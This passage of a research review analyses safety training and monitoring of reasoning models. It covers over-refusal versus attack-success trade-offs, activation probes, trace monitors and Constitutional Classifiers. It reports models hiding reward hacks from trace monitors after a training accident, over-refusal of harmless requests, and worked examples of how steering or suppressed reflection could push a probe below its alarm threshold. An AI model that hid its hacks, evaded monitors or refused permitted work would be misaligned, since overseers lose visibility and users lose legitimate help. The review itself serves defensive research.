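The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones has a *d* of 1. If it raises its threshold for refusing, and so refuses 50% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, *d* is still 1. The value of *d* increases only if the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

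Ri and colleagues did not calculate *d*, but their results imply the values in this table.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 0.78 |
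| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SafeKey | 71.0% | 19.4% | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ThinkSafe | 18.8% | 52.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | RAPO | 44.0% | 67.5% | −0.30 |

On Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 and SafeKey seem mostly to have lowered the threshold for refusing. ThinkSafe and RAPO also improved the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But RAPO did not have this benefit on GPT-OSS-20B, which refused a larger share of harmless requests than of harmful ones after the training. The bell curves are a rough approximation, so small differences in *d* mean little.

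R1-ACT's results are particularly bad for the idea that practising reflection improves judgement. R1-ACT trains models to assess harm explicitly, yet it reduced *d* on Qwen3-8B from 0.43 to 0.13. It also raised over-refusal in all four models that Ri and colleagues tested, and attack success in three of them.

Training on STAR-1 raised attack success on GPT-OSS-20B from 26.5% to 71.7%, so safety examples can weaken a model that already has safety training. This is probably because imitating another model's traces overwrote the policy reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B had learned through deliberative alignment. SafeKey, which also uses traces from another model, had a similar effect, but ThinkSafe, which uses traces the model wrote itself, did not. Comparing STAR-1 with the same examples rewritten by GPT-OSS-20B would test this explanation.

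Ri and colleagues also checked whether training made the traces more deliberative. ThinkSafe and another method that trains on the model's own traces reduced switches between refusing and complying, including those that affected the answer. STAR-1 and SafeKey reduced the total but left the number that affected the answer largely unchanged. As with the defences that work while the model runs, fewer switches are not evidence of better reflection, though they don't rule it out.

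The repaired s1.1 model fits the threshold explanation better. It often still made excuses for complying before it gave a safe answer, but Yong and Bach found that its activations pointed less strongly towards compliance. The training had therefore made the excuses less effective without removing them.

### Rewarding the improvement itself

Most of these methods reward a good final answer or a trace that resembles an example, neither of which shows that reflection improved the answer. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, reward that improvement directly. Their models write a draft, critique it against principles in the prompt and write a final response.

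The models first learn this format from examples. During reinforcement learning, a language model judge rewards the revision if it follows the principles better than the draft. The model being trained could exploit this reward by writing a bad draft and fixing it, so the judge also compares the draft with a response from the untrained model. The principles vary from prompt to prompt, which prevents the model from memorising a fixed set.

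The training made models better at following principles they had not seen before. Across five models, the judge preferred the trained model's responses in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with the untrained model, which was prompted to reflect in a similar way. Four of the trained models also seriously violated the principles less often than their untrained versions.

A model that gets better at following principles might also get better at following harmful ones. Bell and colleagues tested this by supplying principles that encouraged harm. Both the trained and untrained models complied harmfully in 0.2% to 0.4% of cases. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench.

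| Instructions in the prompt | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Safe principles | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful principles | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Reflecting on harmful principles lowered attack success about as much as reflecting on safe ones, even in the untrained model. The harmful principles may have been so obviously malicious that they made the model more cautious. Principles that sounded reasonable but justified harm would be a harder test, and closer to the justifications that models generate on their own.

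Training without any principles left attack success unchanged at 7.5%. Getting better at critique and revision therefore didn't make the model refuse more harmful requests. Most of its refusals may not depend on the critique. Scoring drafts and final responses separately on harmful requests would show how many refusals the critique adds.

### When the trained model can't reflect

Training a model to reflect could create a new weakness if its refusals come to depend on the reasoning trace. Peng and colleagues ran the closest test of this, replacing the entire trace with flawed reasoning and making the model answer immediately. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered StrongREJECT requests safely.

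| Trace before the answer | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Flawed opening, then the model continues | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Flawed throughout | 70.3% | 98.1% |

Being able to reason past the flawed opening raised the share of safe answers by about nine percentage points after ordinary reinforcement learning, but by less than one point after RECAP. The results for a 14-billion-parameter model were similar. When the whole trace was flawed, 73.5% of its answers were safe after ordinary reinforcement learning and 96.5% after RECAP. Peng and colleagues report that RECAP makes models reflect more often, but on these requests the models hardly needed the reflection to refuse. Training a model to recover in its trace can evidently also make it refuse more often when it has no chance to recover.

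The test has two limits. RECAP models had seen many flawed traces during training, so they may have learned to treat a flawed trace as a cue to refuse. Testing with an empty or neutral trace would remove that cue. The requests were also openly harmful, which makes the harm easy to recognise without reasoning.

Responding safely to disguised requests may depend more on the reasoning trace. When Wu and colleagues removed the reasoning of their DeepSeek model before STAR-S training, the share of safe responses rose from 51.8% to 94.4% on one set of jailbreak prompts. On a set that hides requests in program code, the share barely changed, from 3.3% to 3.7%. STAR-S raised it to 88.0% on the code prompts with reasoning on. If the trained model has to work out in its trace what the code is asking for, an attacker who suppressed the trace could undo much of that gain. Running the STAR-S model on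 the same prompts with an empty trace would test this.

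## Monitoring that does not rely on the model's own judgement

If a model's refusals depend on its reflection, an attacker who suppresses the reflection also removes the refusals. Phan and colleagues' checkpoints share this weakness, because their software prompts the model to judge whether its own text is harmful. A separate monitor could still raise an alarm when the model's own check fails. Developers can apply such a monitor to the model's activations, its reasoning trace, or the request together with the final answer.

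These options differ in how much they depend on the model. A probe uses the model's representation of a request, so it can't detect harm the model has not represented. A trace monitor depends on what the model writes in the trace. A classifier that reads the request and the answer depends on neither, but it has to recognise the harm by itself.

### Following a probe's score through the trace

The simplest activation monitor applies a probe at one token, such as the last one before the answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) compared this with two alternatives on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The first, pooling, combines the activations of all the tokens into a single score. The second recalculates the pooled score at every token and tracks how it changes. Each monitor predicted from the prompt and the reasoning trace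 whether the final answer would be harmful.

A single token was a poor basis for prediction because the score changed by an average of 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, between one token and the next. The average AUROC (where 50% is chance) was 72.0% for a single token and 92.5% for the best pooling method.

That method converts each activation into a new list of numbers. It then keeps the highest value each number has reached so far and computes the score from those values. Suppose there are two numbers, one for signs of harm and one for signs of refusal, and the score is the first minus the second. Over three tokens the numbers are (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 4). The highest values so far are (1, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), so the score goes from 1 to 3 to −1. If the fourth token gives (2, 0), the pooled score stays at −1, while the score from a probe that reads each token separately would jump from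 −3 to 2.

The way the score changes provides information that its final value alone does not. A score that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and one that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 end at the same value, but they may precede different answers. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier on features of each sequence of scores, such as its average, its trend and its last value relative to its peak.

The experiments covered every pairing of four training sets with four test sets on all seven models, for 112 combinations. In the 34 combinations where the pooled probe scored below 70%, following the score added 21.7 points on average. When the training and test data both came from WildGuardMix, following the score added only 0.5 to 2.0 points in the Llama-based and Qwen models, but 11.4 and 14.4 points in the two Gemma models.

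Some of the large gains came from probes that had failed completely. On the Aegis test set, the pooled probe for the smaller Gemma model scored 30.7%, so it tended to rank harmless cases above harmful ones. Following the score raised this to 80.2% without training on Aegis. A developer who tested that probe on realistic data would probably never have deployed it, so the average gain of 21.7 points may overstate the practical benefit.

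For harmful answers, the most informative feature was where the score settled towards the end of the trace, and predictions improved as more of the trace was included. This fits the late drop in refusal signals that Yin and colleagues found. A monitor may therefore have to wait until the reasoning is nearly finished to give a reliable warning, although it can still act before the user sees an answer.

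A monitor that reads text has the most difficulty when the trace looks safe but the answer is harmful. Such cases made up 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the pooled probe and the trajectory classifier each caught roughly 40% of them, so activations reveal some harm that is not visible in the trace. The trajectory classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the differences were not statistically significant, so following the score has no proven advantage in these cases.

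### Following a harm signal through the layers

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) tracks a signal through the model's layers instead of through its text. Its method, HERALD, reads only the last token of the prompt, so it can flag a request before the model writes anything.

At each layer, the researchers computed a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and measured how closely the activation pointed along it on a scale from −1 to 1. This value typically started near zero and rose steadily through the layers for harmful prompts, but stayed flat or fluctuated for harmless ones. A small classifier then used seven features of the sequence of values across layers, including the final value, how steadily the values rose and the layer at which they first became high.

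The researchers trained HERALD on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight sets of prompts with four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 84.7 to 89.3. The highest score was with OLMo2-7B, where the final layer's value alone scored 87.8. On the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak, the full sequence of values scored 98.4 and the final value alone scored 96.3. The final layer therefore held most of the useful information, and the earlier layers added a little.

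HERALD's advantage over separate safety classifiers is also smaller than the paper suggests. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that it beat all four classifiers on WildJailbreak whichever model it was used on, but their results show this only for OLMo2-7B. The best separate classifier averaged 87.8 over the eight test sets, more than HERALD averaged on any model except OLMo2-7B. Even on OLMo2-7B, HERALD trailed that classifier by 4.3 points on ToxicChat and 8.4 points on OpenAI's moderation set, where harm more often depends on context.

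The main results don't include a false alarm rate, and F1 is not a substitute for one. A monitor may have a high F1 score on a test set with many harmful prompts and still raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where harmful prompts are rare.

### Could suppression hide the signal?

Neither study suppressed reflection in its main experiments, so neither shows whether the monitors would still work during such an attack. That would depend largely on how the attacker suppressed it. Editing or shortening the trace would not change HERALD's reading, because HERALD finishes before the trace begins. A monitor that follows the trace could lose part of its signal, because its accuracy improves as the model reasons.

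Steering could interfere more directly, because it changes the activations that a probe reads. With the simple probe described earlier (direction (3, 1), cut-off 10), an activation of (4, 3) scores 15 and raises an alarm. If the reflection direction is (1, −3), subtracting it gives (3, 6), which still scores 15 and raises the alarm. If the reflection direction is (2, 1), subtracting it gives (2, 2), which scores only 8, so the monitor misses the request. In a real model, even a change that leaves one probe's score the same could affect a probe at a later layer, because Hu and colleagues found that small changes tend to grow as they pass through the model.

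Researchers could test whether a probe depends on the model's reflection by keeping the probe and its threshold unchanged, suppressing reflection, and measuring how many harmful requests the probe still catches. The test matters most for suppression through prompts, prefilled answers or a developer's fine-tuning service, because someone who has the model's weights can run it without the monitor.

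Attackers might also target the monitor. Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that someone who knew HERALD's directions might be able to design prompts that evade it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues warn that their findings could help someone train a model to mask its internal states.

### What a missing safety check in the trace means

A missing evaluation of harm in the trace is weak evidence of suppressed reflection, because a model can judge harm without writing about it, as the distilled DeepSeek models seem to do when their traces are empty. Most harmless requests also need no discussion of harm, so a monitor that flagged its absence would constantly raise false alarms. Looking for harmful plans or content in the trace gives a monitor stronger evidence.

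Reading the trace this way works moderately well. Chrabąszcz and colleagues gave the traces to three other language models and asked them to predict whether the answer would be harmful. The models' AUROC ranged from 66.0% to 87.8%, usually below that of the pooled probes. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained to detect harm and also had access to the prompt.

Training can make traces less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google uses the accident to explain why it doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its trace.

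A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for an accident in a small training run. The run was not part of any production model, so the accident did not affect Argon. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted those terms would have shown hacking falling by more than half, when it had probably increased.

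In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. With the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so the traces kept some value. The experiment concerned cheating on tasks, not harmful requests, but a developer who penalised a model for writing about harm in its trace could plausibly get the same result, with fewer warning signs and no less harmful compliance.

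OpenAI found that models struggle to control their traces when instructed to. The accident makes this less reassuring, because it shows that training can change traces in ways that instructions can't. The finding also has exceptions. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its trace than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

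### Translating activations into text

Anthropic expects reasoning traces to become less useful for monitoring because more of a model's thinking may happen outside them (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the traces of GPT-6 Astra were harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

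One response is to translate the activations into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

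During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented a conversation as a test without writing that it was one, and the researchers supported this finding with other methods. A similar description could show that a model had recognised harm without mentioning it, which neither the trace nor a simple probe score would make clear. A description can mention something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe gives one number for a property chosen in advance.

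The weakness is that the training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the activation, not for being true, and a description with a false detail might still help. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Checking the request together with the answer

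A separate classifier can judge the conversation without access to the model's reasoning. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial conversations it generates from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved the system for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

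The earlier system checked the request and the answer separately, so it could miss harm that was clear only when the two were read together. The researchers replaced this with a classifier that reads both, then looked for ways to run it with less compute. In the final version, a probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict on those exchanges combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

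The table compares four versions. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Serious breaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer checked separately | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Checked together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
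| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system's clearest advantage is how little extra computing it needs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of classifiers, which had lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

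The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because its rate of 0.005 serious breaks per thousand attempts comes from a single break in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 breaks, so finding only one could be luck. The attackers in these tests also weren't the strongest available. Experts outside the main testing programme found attacks on the version with two classifiers that worked across all the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

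In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the best version of the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Combining it with the classifier lowered the miss rate further. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so attackers could not adapt them to the probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

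Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt version of the earlier system in the table, which refused 0.073%. The company also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but it covers every query the system flagged, including any real attacks in the traffic.

The final design may be more vulnerable to suppressed reflection than the version with two classifiers. Its classifier reads only text, so changes to Claude's activations can't affect it directly, but it checks only the exchanges that the probe passes on. If suppression lowered the probe's score enough, the classifier would never check the harmful answer. Screening with a small separate classifier avoids this problem but takes about eight times as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues did not test either system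 with reflection suppressed.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9 harmful requests and flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only 9 of about 1,009 alerts are real. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

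*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags. Here *π* is 0.0001, and the result is 0.9%.

A second check can improve this greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. In the table, the second check is assumed to be as accurate as the first monitor.

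| Rule for raising an alert | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check flags the request | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Both flag it, with independent mistakes | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Both flag it, but the second repeats 20% of the first's false alarms | 8.1 | 200 | 3.9% |
| Either flags it, with independent mistakes | 9.9 | 1,990 | 0.5% |

Requiring both checks to agree removes 99% of the false alarms and misses about one more harmful request. Most of this benefit disappears if both checks react to the same harmless features, such as a chemistry student's use of a dangerous-sounding term. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attack attempts correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. This is a good reason to pair a probe with a classifier, though it doesn't directly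 show how often both would flag the same harmless requests.

In their system, the first check (the probe) can be oversensitive because the second (the classifier) clears most of what it flags. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier, or 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges, but the system refused only 50. If 10 of the 100,000 had been harmful and the system had caught them all, 40 of the 50 refusals would have been mistakes. Without the second check, refusing everything the probe flagged would have meant 5,490 mistakes.

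The same arithmetic limits how a developer could use the trajectory monitor in its hardest cases. If 10 of 100,000 traces looked safe but led to harmful answers, a monitor that caught 40% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless traces would raise about 5,000 alerts, of which 4 would be real. Such a monitor could select exchanges for a closer check, but it would be a poor basis for refusing requests or suspending accounts.

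These figures would change if suppressing reflection weakened the first check's signal. Suppose the first check, a probe, now caught only 45% of harmful requests, while a separate classifier still caught 90%. Requiring both to flag a request would catch about 4 of the 10 harmful requests instead of 8. Alerting when either flags a request would still catch more than 9, but would raise nearly 2,000 false alarms. Lowering the probe's threshold could recover some of the missed requests with fewer final false alarms than alerting on either flag, as long as the classifier still checked everything the probe flagged.
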